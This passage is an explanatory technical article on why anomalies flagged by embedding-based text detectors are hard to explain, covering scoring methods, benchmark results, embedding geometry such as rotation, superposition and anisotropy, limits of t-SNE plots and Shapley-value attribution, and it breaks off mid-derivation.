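# Why anomalies found in language-model embeddings are hard to explain and trace to a cause

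## How an embedding-based anomaly detector works

Anomaly detection is the search for items that differ from what is normal in a given setting, such as a card payment far above the customer's usual spending or a spam message among private ones. An embedding-based text detector turns each text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of texts assumed to be normal, and flags the text if the difference is large. *TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) lists fraud detection, spam detection, misinformation and content moderation among the uses.

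A moderator or security analyst then reviews the flag and sees the text, a score such as 0.47, and the threshold that the score exceeded. The score shows only where the text ranks. Benabderrahmane, Valtchev and colleagues (2025) remark in *APT-LLM* that security analysts need clear rationales for flagged anomalies. The detector they built to detect computer attacks outputs an error value and a yes-or-no flag.

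Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the notion of an anomaly a precise form. Let $p^+$ be the probability density of normal items, high where normal items are common and low where they are scarce. The anomalies are the set

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

for some small threshold $\tau$. Nobody knows $p^+$ for emails or product reviews, so a detector has to estimate the thin regions from a reference set, a collection of normal texts.

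This definition does not specify why an item lies in a low-density region. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which cats are the normal class. A dog comes from a different distribution, a LaPerm is a rare but genuine cat, and a newly bred kind of cat means that what counts as normal has changed. Some authors call these cases an anomaly, an outlier, and a novelty, respectively, but the detection methods are essentially the same for all three, so a high score could result from any of them.

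### From text to embedding

The model that turns a text into an embedding is called the encoder. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Benabderrahmane and colleagues give the example of a computer log they rewrote as English, which begins "Process 123 has event open a file and event write to the file". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, splits this into tokens such as "Process", "123" and "event", adds a marker token at each end, and computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token. Each vector depends on the surrounding text, so the one for "open" would differ if no write or network transfer followed it.

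A detector needs one vector per text, whatever the text's length, and pooling supplies it. The commonest rule is the average. If the text has $T$ tokens with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the embedding is

$$x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t .$$

Other rules keep only one token's vector, such as that of BERT's opening marker or the text's final token. Each number in $x$ is a dimension, and none of them has a fixed meaning such as "politeness" or "about money". The encoders that Xiao and Fan compare produce vectors with 300 to 4,096 dimensions.

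Very different sets of token vectors can have the same average, so the pooled average alone does not determine which vectors produced it.

### Four ways to compute the score

The detector's remaining job is to turn $x$ into an anomaly score. Write $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the embeddings of the reference set.

The nearest-neighbour detector sorts the reference texts by their distance from $x$ and returns the distance to the $k$-th closest, $r_{(k)}$:

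$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert x - r_{(k)} \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(x_j - r_{(k),j}\right)^2}$$

Here $j$ runs over the $d$ dimensions. Xiao and Fan use $k = 3$; a value above 1 keeps a single near-duplicate in the reference set from hiding an anomaly. Once the neighbours are sorted by distance, the score depends on one reference text, which the analyst can look up and read.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far $x$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the reference set, and adjusts for the spread and correlation of the dimensions through their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

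$$s_{\text{M}}(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

For example, suppose there are two dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second point scores higher because it breaks the usual pattern, although neither of its coordinates is unusual on its own. Ruff and colleagues note that this scoring is equivalent to fitting a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the reference set and measuring how likely $x$ is under it.

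A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the normal texts. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The usual choice is $K(r, x) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert r - x \rVert^2)$, which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that $\gamma$ sets. The kernel implicitly places the embeddings in a space of many more dimensions, where training looks for the flat surface that separates the reference texts from the origin by the widest margin. The score is

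$$s_{\text{SVM}}(x) = \rho - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(r_i, x),$$

with the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$ coming out of training. Only reference texts on or beyond the boundary get a weight above zero. A text counts as anomalous when its weighted similarity to them falls short of $\rho$.

An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to restore it. Call the squeezing half $C$ and the restoring half $D$. The score is the reconstruction error,

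$$s_{\text{AE}}(x) = \lVert x - D(C(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

The network trains on normal embeddings and learns the regularities that let it compress them, so it reconstructs an embedding without those regularities inaccurately. The narrow layer, or some other restriction, is essential because, as Ruff and colleagues point out, the best solution would otherwise be to copy the input, and the network would learn nothing about normality.

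Whichever formula produces the score, someone has to set a threshold for flagging a text. Benabderrahmane and colleagues suggest using a percentile of the scores of known normal samples. A threshold at the 99th percentile will by definition flag roughly one normal text in a hundred, and the analyst will see these false alarms alongside the real anomalies.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually evaluate the ranking as a whole, so they don't have to choose a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal text. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) summarizes how precision, the share of flagged texts that are real anomalies, changes as texts further down the ranking are flagged.

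If a detector ranks ten texts and the two anomalies among them come second and fifth, there are 16 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal text. The first anomaly ranks above seven of the eight normal texts and the second ranks above five, so the anomaly ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and AUROC is 0.75. A common method for calculating AUPRC averages the precision at each anomaly's rank, which is 1/2 at second place and 2/5 at fifth, giving 0.45.

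If we replace each normal text with a hundred like it, AUROC stays at 0.75, because each anomaly still ranks above the same share of normal texts. But the anomalies are now at ranks 101 and 302, where precision is 1/101 and 2/302, so AUPRC drops below 0.01. When anomalies are this rare, a detector can have an AUROC of 0.75 and still make an analyst who works down the list read a hundred normal texts before reaching the first anomaly.

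### Simple detectors against deep ones

Text-ADBench is the broadest comparison of such detectors on text. Xiao and Fan tested every pairing of 33 embeddings and ten detectors, or 330 combinations, on each task. The embeddings come from GloVe (a table of fixed word vectors from Stanford), BERT, three commercial OpenAI embedding models, and versions of the open language models LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral that a separate research project, LLM2Vec, had adapted for embedding. For the LLaMA and Mistral models, they tried three pooling rules: the average, a weighted average, and the last token alone. Seven of the detectors are simple and three are deep, meaning they train their own neural network on the embeddings.

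The results cover twelve tasks, which Xiao and Fan built from eight text-classification datasets by labeling some classes normal and others anomalous. In one task, positive film reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies. In another, the normal emails come from two busy accounts at the energy company Enron, and the anomalies come from accounts with only one email each.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the twelve tasks, for six of the ten detectors. Among these, the local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around a text is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. Deep SVDD trains a network to pull normal data into a small sphere. DPAD trains a network to pack normal data densely, then applies a nearest-neighbour score.

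| Detector | Kind | GloVe | Mean over all 33 embeddings | Best embedding for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th nearest neighbour | simple | 67.64 | 77.74 | 90.71 |
| One-class support vector machine | simple | 68.57 | 74.69 | 89.66 |
| Local outlier factor | simple | 74.14 | 78.28 | 88.23 |
| Autoencoder | deep | 67.13 | 78.88 | 89.45 |
| DPAD | deep | 71.30 | 75.12 | 87.26 |
| Deep SVDD | deep | 58.07 | 70.05 | 85.03 |

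With the best embedding for each detector, the nearest-neighbour rule beats every deep method. Those scores overstate how well all the detectors would do in practice, because picking the best embedding requires labelled anomalies, which an operator seldom has. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder scores highest, about a point above the nearest-neighbour rule. DPAD scores exactly 50 with the OpenAI embeddings on several tasks, which looks more like failed training than a weak method, and this lowers the deep methods' averages. It is therefore safest to conclude, as Xiao and Fan do, that deep detectors show no advantage on embeddings from large language models.

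The choice of embedding matters far more than the choice of detector. On the task built from Reuters news articles, the nearest-neighbour detector scores 52.54 with BERT's opening-marker vector and 96.58 with OpenAI's largest embedding model. With that OpenAI model, nine of the ten detectors score between 91.5 and 99.2, and the tenth, DPAD, scores 50. Pooling, the method of turning token vectors into a single text vector, also matters. On a task built from scientific abstracts, one version of LLaMA-2 averages 67.18 across detectors with the closing token's vector and 49.95, about chance level, with the plain mean of the token vectors.

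Xiao and Fan also found that they could predict missing entries in their full grids of results. They hid half the AUROC values in a grid and recovered them with an average error of 3 to 7 per cent, using a model with one factor for each embedding and one for each detector. The error is low partly because the values mostly lie between 50 and 100, which limits how much they can vary. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a good embedding helps most detectors at once.

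A nearest-neighbour score is a distance that anyone can recompute by hand, and every term in it can be inspected. This simple rule detects anomalies as well as a deep detector, which would add a second neural network to explain. Much of the difficulty of explaining an anomaly therefore seems to lie in the encoder, which turns words into numbers. This is a reasonable inference from accuracy figures, but the benchmark does not measure explainability.

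Embeddings do poorly on the benchmark's film-review task, where the average over detectors never rises above 56.46 for any embedding. AUPRC reaches 66.96, but a random ranking would score about 62.5 because 62.5 per cent of the test reviews are anomalies. In a smaller trial, Xiao and Fan put a hundred normal texts in a chat model's prompt and asked it to score new ones directly. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73.13 on the film reviews, while the best of four embedding-based detectors scored 54.68. Across all twelve tasks, however, the best embedding-based detector scored 81.08 and the prompted model 55.91. Any reader can tell praise from complaint, but that difference hardly moves these vectors relative to their neighbours, so distance in the embedding space need not match what a person would call odd.

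### A security application

Anomalies make up between 12 and 62.5 per cent of the benchmark's test texts, but they are much rarer in security work. Benabderrahmane and colleagues looked for advanced persistent threats, attacks in which an intruder stays hidden in a network for a long time and blends in with legitimate activity. Their data come from a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and record what each process on a computer did. Attacks make up as little as 0.004 per cent of the processes.

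Benabderrahmane and colleagues' system describes each process's actions in a sentence, embeds the sentence, and uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the anomaly score. They paired five encoders with three kinds of autoencoder. On one Linux dataset, the best pairing with ALBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best pairings with MiniLM and DistilBERT, two other compact encoders, reached 0.74 and 0.59. To compare their system with older methods, they chose the pairing with the highest AUROC on each dataset and reported that same AUROC. On one Windows dataset, it was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for a one-class support vector machine. Some of that lead may come from choosing the best of fifteen results.

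The 0.95 means that, on average, 5 per cent of normal processes score higher than an attack. The Linux datasets of this type hold about 247,000 and 282,000 processes, with 25 and 46 attacks among them, so 5 per cent is more than 12,000 processes in each. Benabderrahmane and colleagues do not report AUPRC, which would have reflected this imbalance. With so many possible false alarms for each real attack, an analyst who cannot see why a process scored high has little basis for sorting them.

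### A running example and three questions

An invented example makes the later methods easier to compare. A shop runs a nearest-neighbour detector on product reviews. The encoder gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, pooling averages these vectors, the reference set holds 10,000 earlier reviews of kitchen appliances, and $k$ is 3. The threshold, 0.42, is the 99th percentile of the scores of normal reviews. A new 200-token review of a kettle praises the handle, complains about the lid and, in the middle of a sentence about limescale, contains the six-token phrase "the tribunal adjourned until Thursday". The review scores 0.47, so the detector flags it. The shop's moderator sees the score and the review, with no words marked.

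"Why was this flagged?" can mean at least three things here.

Explaining an anomaly score can mean identifying which dimensions raised it. The squared distance to the third-nearest review is a sum of 768 squared differences, one for each dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated exactly. For example, dimension 412 might contribute 6 per cent of the total, but this doesn't help a moderator who does not know what dimension 412 stands for.

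Explaining an anomaly can mean identifying which words raised the score. Words affect the score only through the encoder and the pooling step. The six tokens of the tribunal phrase make up 3 per cent of the average, but they also alter the vectors of the 194 tokens around them, because every token vector depends on its context. The phrase's share of the score could therefore be well above 3 per cent, or below it.

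It can also mean "What made this text unusual?" The reviewer may have pasted a line from another window by mistake, or someone may be assembling fake reviews from scraps of other documents, with more to come. The reference set may also contain so few reviews this long that the kettle review might have crossed the threshold even without the phrase about the tribunal. The moderator can test that last possibility by deleting the phrase and scoring the review again. To tell a mistake from fraud, the moderator would need to know things about the reviewer that the 768 numbers may not contain.

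## Why an embedding cannot be read dimension by dimension

The shop's moderator can calculate that dimension 412 contributed 6 per cent of the kettle review's squared distance, but an individual dimension usually has no meaning that the moderator could look up. There are several independent reasons for this, so fixing one leaves the others in place.

### Rotating the axes

Suppose someone rotates every embedding, the new review's and the reference set's alike, by the same amount. In $d$ dimensions this means multiplying each embedding by a $d \times d$ matrix $Q$ for which $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Every number in every embedding changes, but the distance between a text $x$ and a reference text $r$ does not:

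$$\lVert Qx - Qr \rVert^2 = (x-r)^{\top} Q^{\top} Q\,(x-r) = \lVert x - r \rVert^2$$

Cosine similarity, the other common way to compare embeddings, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way. Lengths survive the rotation by the line above, and so does the dot product:

$$\frac{(Qx)^{\top}(Qr)}{\lVert Qx \rVert\,\lVert Qr \rVert} = \frac{x^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,r}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert} = \frac{x^{\top}r}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

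For Mahalanobis distance, the rotation turns the mean into $Q\mu$ and the covariance matrix into $Q\Sigma Q^{\top}$, whose inverse is $Q\Sigma^{-1}Q^{\top}$. The squared distance becomes

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}Q^{\top}\,\bigl(Q\Sigma^{-1}Q^{\top}\bigr)\,Q(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which is what it was before. The one-class support vector machine with the usual kernel inherits the result, because that kernel depends only on distances.

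Rotating the axes does, however, change each dimension's share of the squared distance. If a text and its neighbour differ by $(0.3, 0.4)$ in two dimensions, the distance is 0.5, and the dimensions contribute 36 and 64 per cent of its square. Rotating the axes so that the first one points along the difference turns it into $(0.5, 0)$, with shares of 100 and 0 per cent. In 768 dimensions, a rotation can put all of the kettle review's 0.47 on dimension 412, or none of it. A shop that used a rotated copy of the encoder would flag the same reviews with the same scores, but its moderator would get a different list of the dimensions that contributed most.

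The proof covers only scores built from distances and angles. An isolation forest depends on the axes, because it separates items by splitting the data on one randomly chosen dimension at a time. In Xiao and Fan's comparison of detectors, it averaged an AUROC of 67.96 over all embeddings, about ten points below the nearest-neighbour rule. This is weak evidence that the axes hold little information useful to a detector, since isolation forests may struggle with hundreds of dimensions for other reasons.

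### Training can favour some axes

The proof does not rule out that training gave the encoder's own axes a meaning. Many encoders are trained to give similar texts a high cosine similarity, and rotating the output does not change that objective either. If training depended on the objective alone, the final axes would be arbitrary.

Most language models, however, are trained with Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of that parameter's gradient (the slope of the training error with respect to it). Adam does this by squaring the gradient entry by entry, and Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes Adam's dependence on the axes to this squaring. Squaring the entries of $(1, 0)$ and then rotating by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, while rotating first and then squaring gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Plain gradient descent doesn't square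 the gradient, so rotating the starting point rotates the result in the same way.

Singh tested this on copies of a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and its successors. The copies computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens. Copies trained with gradient descent stayed equivalent, but those trained with the Adam optimizer diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that control their attention differed by 56 per cent.

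Other experiments rotated the parameters and measured how well Adam then trained the model. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse after the rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports a similar drop in performance for transformers but almost none for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, so the advantage of the standard axes depends on the architecture.

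These results concern parameters, but *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links Adam-like algorithms to extreme values in particular dimensions of a transformer's internal vectors, which are closer to embeddings. When a model is trained with OrthoAdam, a modified algorithm that does its averaging in a rotated set of axes, the extreme values almost disappear. Training can evidently produce unusually large values in particular dimensions, but those dimensions need not correspond to anything a person would name.

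A few single dimensions can be read. SONAR, a model from Meta, encodes a sentence of text or speech as one vector, which a decoder can turn back into a sentence. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026) found that certain SONAR dimensions respond to perturbations and can indicate that decoding has gone wrong. They also tried to repair faulty outputs by changing those dimensions. However, they had to establish what the dimensions meant by experiment, and they studied decoder failures, a narrower kind of anomaly than an odd product review. A moderator might find that dimension 412 is readable too, but would have to run the experiment on that encoder, and the result would give no reason to expect the same of dimension 413.

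### More features than dimensions

If rotation were the only obstacle, turning the axes the right way would remove it. For example, an encoder might represent "complains" and "mentions a lid" by two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes. Both dimensions would then respond to both properties, but turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each property its own dimension.

Superposition rules out this cure. The term describes a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "is written in French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the usual model, in which an embedding is a sum of feature directions. With $M$ features, directions $w_i$ of length 1 and feature values $f_i$,

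$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, w_i, \qquad M > d.$$

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the $M$ directions must overlap. Anyone who measures feature 1 by projecting the embedding onto its direction gets

$$x^{\top} w_1 = f_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} f_i\,(w_i^{\top} w_1),$$

and the sum on the right is interference from other features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Red is at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and blue at $(-0.5, -0.87)$, so they are 120 degrees apart and each pair has a dot product of $-0.5$. All three colours have a nonzero value in the first dimension, and a value of $-0.5$ there fits green and blue equally well. When only green is present, projecting the embedding onto the red, green and blue vectors gives $-0.5$, 1 and $-0.5$. Setting negative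 values to zero (a ReLU) then recovers the right answer. When red and green are both present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$, so the ReLU leaves the right colours but at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel to give $(0, 0)$, and the colours cannot be recovered from the embedding.

The scheme therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one text. That is plausible for language, since most texts don't mention a tribunal, for example. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at Anthropic reported training small networks on artificial data with known sparse features. The networks packed in more features than they had dimensions, and arranged them in shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The team added that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

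Reading one dimension, or any fixed weighted sum of dimensions, is a linear readout, and linear readouts recover features in superposition poorly. Shi and colleagues describe two sparse features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With many features, a single linear map that recovers every combination of $k$ active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as $k^2$, whereas methods that search for a sparse solution can work with roughly $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from many vectors, rely on sparse recovery being possible with this few dimensions.

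The model of features as single directions may also be too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work on interpretable features with a more complicated geometry, which even a complete list of directions $w_i$ would not fully describe.

### A few dimensions can dominate

Embeddings also fill their space unevenly, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. The average would be near 0 if the token vectors pointed evenly in all directions. It was well above 0 in almost every layer, so the vectors occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, the average was almost 1.

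Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a handful of dimensions produce most of the average cosine similarity between tokens. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, so they computed each dimension's share for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models with 768 dimensions each. In two layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one dimension supplied over 99 per cent of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the mean over all the others was about $-0.08$.

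A large constant value would raise every similarity equally without changing how the pairs rank, so they also checked whether these "rogue" dimensions account for the differences between pairs. They removed the top dimensions and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining ones explained.

| Model and layer | Top 1 removed | Top 3 removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
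| BERT, layer 12 | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GloVe | 98.7% | 95.4% |

In BERT's eleventh layer, the similarity of two tokens depends almost entirely on one number out of 768. Euclidean distance gave similar results. GloVe, whose word vectors do not change with context, does not have this problem.

A single high-variance dimension can dominate a distance-based anomaly score. Suppose 767 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 30. That one dimension accounts for $900/(900+767)$, or 54 per cent, of the expected squared distance between two unrelated texts. If an odd phrase moves some other dimension by five standard deviations, it adds 25 to a squared distance that averages over 3,300, so the detector will probably miss the phrase. When the detector does flag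 a text, the dominant dimension will usually be the largest contributor to the score, whatever the text is about.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that most influenced the model's word predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. They measured this influence by setting individual dimensions to zero and checking how much the predictions changed. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Someone who investigated a top-ranked dimension might therefore find a readable meaning, but one that only reflects something like the number of commas in the text.

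Their remedy is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. However, standardization depends on the axes. In the example above, a thorough rotation would spread the large variance over all 768 dimensions. Each would then have about the same standard deviation, so dividing by it would correct almost nothing. Standardization does work on real models, which is further evidence that training favours particular axes.

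These measurements used token vectors from models not trained to compare texts. Encoders trained for that purpose produce more even embeddings. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found this for sentence encoders fine-tuned on translated sentence pairs. In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (ACL 2026), Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi studied the effect on anomaly detection, mostly using classification tasks adapted from MTEB, a standard benchmark for embeddings. Detectors worked better with similarity-trained encoders, and a simple correction to the finished embeddings improved detection significantly. This fits Xiao and Fan's finding that the embedding matters more than the detector, and it suggests that geometry is part of the reason.

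Better detection of this sort does little to make individual dimensions easier to read. Whitening, a common correction, multiplies the centred embedding by a matrix $W$ chosen so that all dimensions become uncorrelated with variance 1, which requires $W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$. Euclidean distance between whitened embeddings then accounts for spread and correlation just as Mahalanobis distance does. No single dimension dominates after whitening, but each new dimension is a weighted sum of the old ones. The choice among infinitely many sets of axes is also arbitrary again, because if $W$ meets the requirement, so does $QW$ for any rotation $Q$, since $(QW)^{\top}(QW) = W^{\top}W$.

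### Context mixes the token vectors

A moderator who gives up on dimensions might turn to the token vectors, on the assumption that the vector for "tribunal" at least belongs to the word "tribunal". It does so only at the model's input. In each layer of a transformer, attention adds to every token's vector a weighted sum of the others. Leaving out some details, the vector at position $t$ becomes

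$$h_t' = h_t + \sum_{s=1}^{T} a_{ts}\, V h_s,$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{ts}$, which sum to 1 over $s$, depend on the text. BERT lets every token draw on every other, and its standard version repeats the step in twelve layers. After the first, the vector for "limescale" contains a little of "tribunal". After the second, it also contains a little of whatever the neighbours of "limescale" had picked up from "tribunal" in the first.

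The last-layer vector at position $t$ therefore contains information about the whole text, weighted towards token $t$ to an unknown degree. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn about this for methods that explain a similarity score by matching the token vectors of two texts. A match between two token vectors cannot be read as a match between two input tokens, because contextualization may obscure what each input token contributed.

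It is hard to measure the extent of the mixing from similarities alone. In the later layers of several models, the embeddings of two random words are almost as similar as those of the same word in two different contexts. This could mean that context has nearly erased the word, but Timkey and van Schijndel also attribute this pattern to the rogue dimensions, so the word may still be largely present in the other dimensions, which number about 760.

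### Averaging dilutes a local anomaly

Pooling then compresses the token vectors into one. The kettle review's 200 token vectors hold $200 \times 768 = 153{,}600$ numbers, and its embedding holds 768.

A change to one token does get through, but in a reduced form. Let the vector of token $s$ change from $h_s$ to $h_s + \delta$ while the others stay fixed. The new mean is

$$x' = \frac{1}{T}\Bigl(\sum_{t \neq s} h_t + h_s + \delta\Bigr) = x + \frac{\delta}{T}.$$

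The embedding moves in the direction of $\delta$ by $1/T$ of $\delta$'s length. If $\delta$ has length 10, the kettle review's embedding moves by $10/200 = 0.05$. The same change would move the embedding of a ten-token review by 1.

The size of the shift also limits how much the score can change. Moving a point by 0.05 changes its distance to any other point by at most 0.05, so its distance to the third-nearest review can't change by more than that. The kettle review exceeded its threshold by 0.05. One altered token could just account for that margin, but only if it moved the embedding directly away from the relevant neighbours.

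If each of the tribunal phrase's six tokens contributes a change of length 10 in the same direction, the embedding moves by 0.30. If the six changes are mutually perpendicular, their combined length is $10\sqrt{6}$, or about 24.5, and the embedding moves by only 0.12. The phrase can also change the vectors of the tokens around it. Suppose it shifts each of the other 194 token vectors by 0.1 in a common direction. These shifts move the embedding by $194 \times 0.1 / 200 = 0.097$, almost twice the 0.05 produced by a change of length 10 to a single token. A phrase can therefore affect the score mainly through words that look ordinary, and inspecting only the most unusual token vectors would miss this effect.

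*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) splits token vectors into components and shows that averaging the vectors (mean pooling) preserves some components and loses others. Some aspects of meaning remain isolated in linear subspaces, or groups of directions. This suggests that an embedding can be partly read by looking for these directions, which need not match its numbered dimensions.

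Using only the last token's vector avoids the factor $1/T$, but any information in the embedding about earlier words must then have reached that position through attention. Detectors that score each token separately also avoid averaging, but they still work with mixed vectors.

### What two-dimensional plots leave out

Analysts often try to see an anomaly by plotting the embeddings in two dimensions, usually with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods try to keep neighbours together. For each pair of texts $i$ and $j$ at distance $D_{ij}$, t-SNE computes an affinity

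$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-D_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-D_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts. It then moves points around the page until affinities computed from their positions there resemble the originals.

The individual dimensions enter only through $D_{ij}$, so a plot can show the kettle review off to one side without showing which dimensions or words put it there. The moderator would see the same dot whether the cause was the tribunal phrase or the length of the review. The plot's axes carry no information either. Li and Mossel (2026) note in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that rotating or shifting a finished map gives another map that is exactly as good.

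Even the separation between clusters in a t-SNE plot is less reliable than it looks. Earlier proofs established that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters as separate, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that clusters that look separate in the plot may not be well separated in the data. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in t-SNE's similarity formula by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the plot stays the same. With $C = 100$, for example, distances of 1 and 2 become 10.05 and 10.20, so a text that was twice as far away as another is now barely farther.

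t-SNE represents outliers worst, because the affinities from each text sum to 1 however remote the text is, so t-SNE has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that, with many points, no finished t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by a gap of more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions. Bergam and colleagues also embedded 2,225 BBC news articles with RoBERTa and added 1,100 artificial outliers, and the topic clusters in the plot looked no worse. They call t-SNE the wrong tool for outlier detection. In preliminary tests, they found several of the same faults in UMAP, although a single badly placed point did less damage.

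Any method of plotting embeddings in two dimensions causes some distortion. Li and Mossel restate a standard result that if points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, then however they are drawn in a bounded region of the plane, almost every point lands very close to another that was originally far away. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so the result indicates a risk but does not predict how a given plot will look.

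Principal component analysis, an older method, plots the data along the directions in which they vary most. It kept most of the fraudulent transactions apart, and each of its axes is an explicit weighted sum of the original dimensions. The analyst can list the 768 weights but can't say what the dimensions represent. Principal component analysis can also hide the kind of anomaly that Mahalanobis distance catches. In the earlier example of two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, the direction of greatest variation runs through $(1, 1)$. The anomalous point, $(1, -1)$, falls at 0 along that direction, in the middle of the normal data.

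## Dividing the score among the embedding's dimensions

Squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per dimension, so dividing it takes no method at all. Squared Mahalanobis distance is harder to divide. Write $z = x - \mu$ for a text's displacement from the mean and $\omega_{jk}$ for the entries of the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$. Then

$$s_{\text{M}}(x)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \omega_{jk}\, z_j z_k ,$$

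and every term with $j \neq k$ belongs to two dimensions at once. In the earlier example with two dimensions of unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the point $(1, -1)$ has a squared distance of 20. Each dimension's own term comes to 5.26, and the remaining 9.47 belongs to the pair.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists have a standard rule for such cases. The Shapley value, from 1953, divides what a group of players earns together. Each player gets the average of what they add to the total on joining, taken over all the orders in which the group could assemble. With $p$ players and $v(S)$ for the earnings of a subgroup $S$, player $j$ receives

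$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

*Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) treats the dimensions as the players. For a set $S$ of dimensions, the earnings $v(S)$ are the squared Mahalanobis distance of an artificial vector that has the text's values in the dimensions of $S$ and the mean in all the others.

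Each value in $(1, -1)$ is only one standard deviation from its mean. Keeping only dimension 1 gives the vector $(1, 0)$, which has a squared distance of 5.26. Keeping only dimension 2 also gives 5.26, and adding dimension 1 then raises the total to 20, a gain of 14.74. Dimension 1 gets the average of 5.26 and 14.74, which is 10, and dimension 2 gets 10 by the same calculation.

This is the only division of these earnings that has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the squared distance. Two dimensions that add the same amount to every set get equal shares. If a new mean or covariance matrix makes a dimension add at least as much to every set as before, its share does not fall. These properties make the division fair, but they don't guarantee that the dimension with the largest share is the one where something went wrong.

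Computed from the definition, one dimension's share of a 768-dimensional embedding would require an average over $2^{767}$ sets, a number with 231 digits. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser proved that the average reduces to

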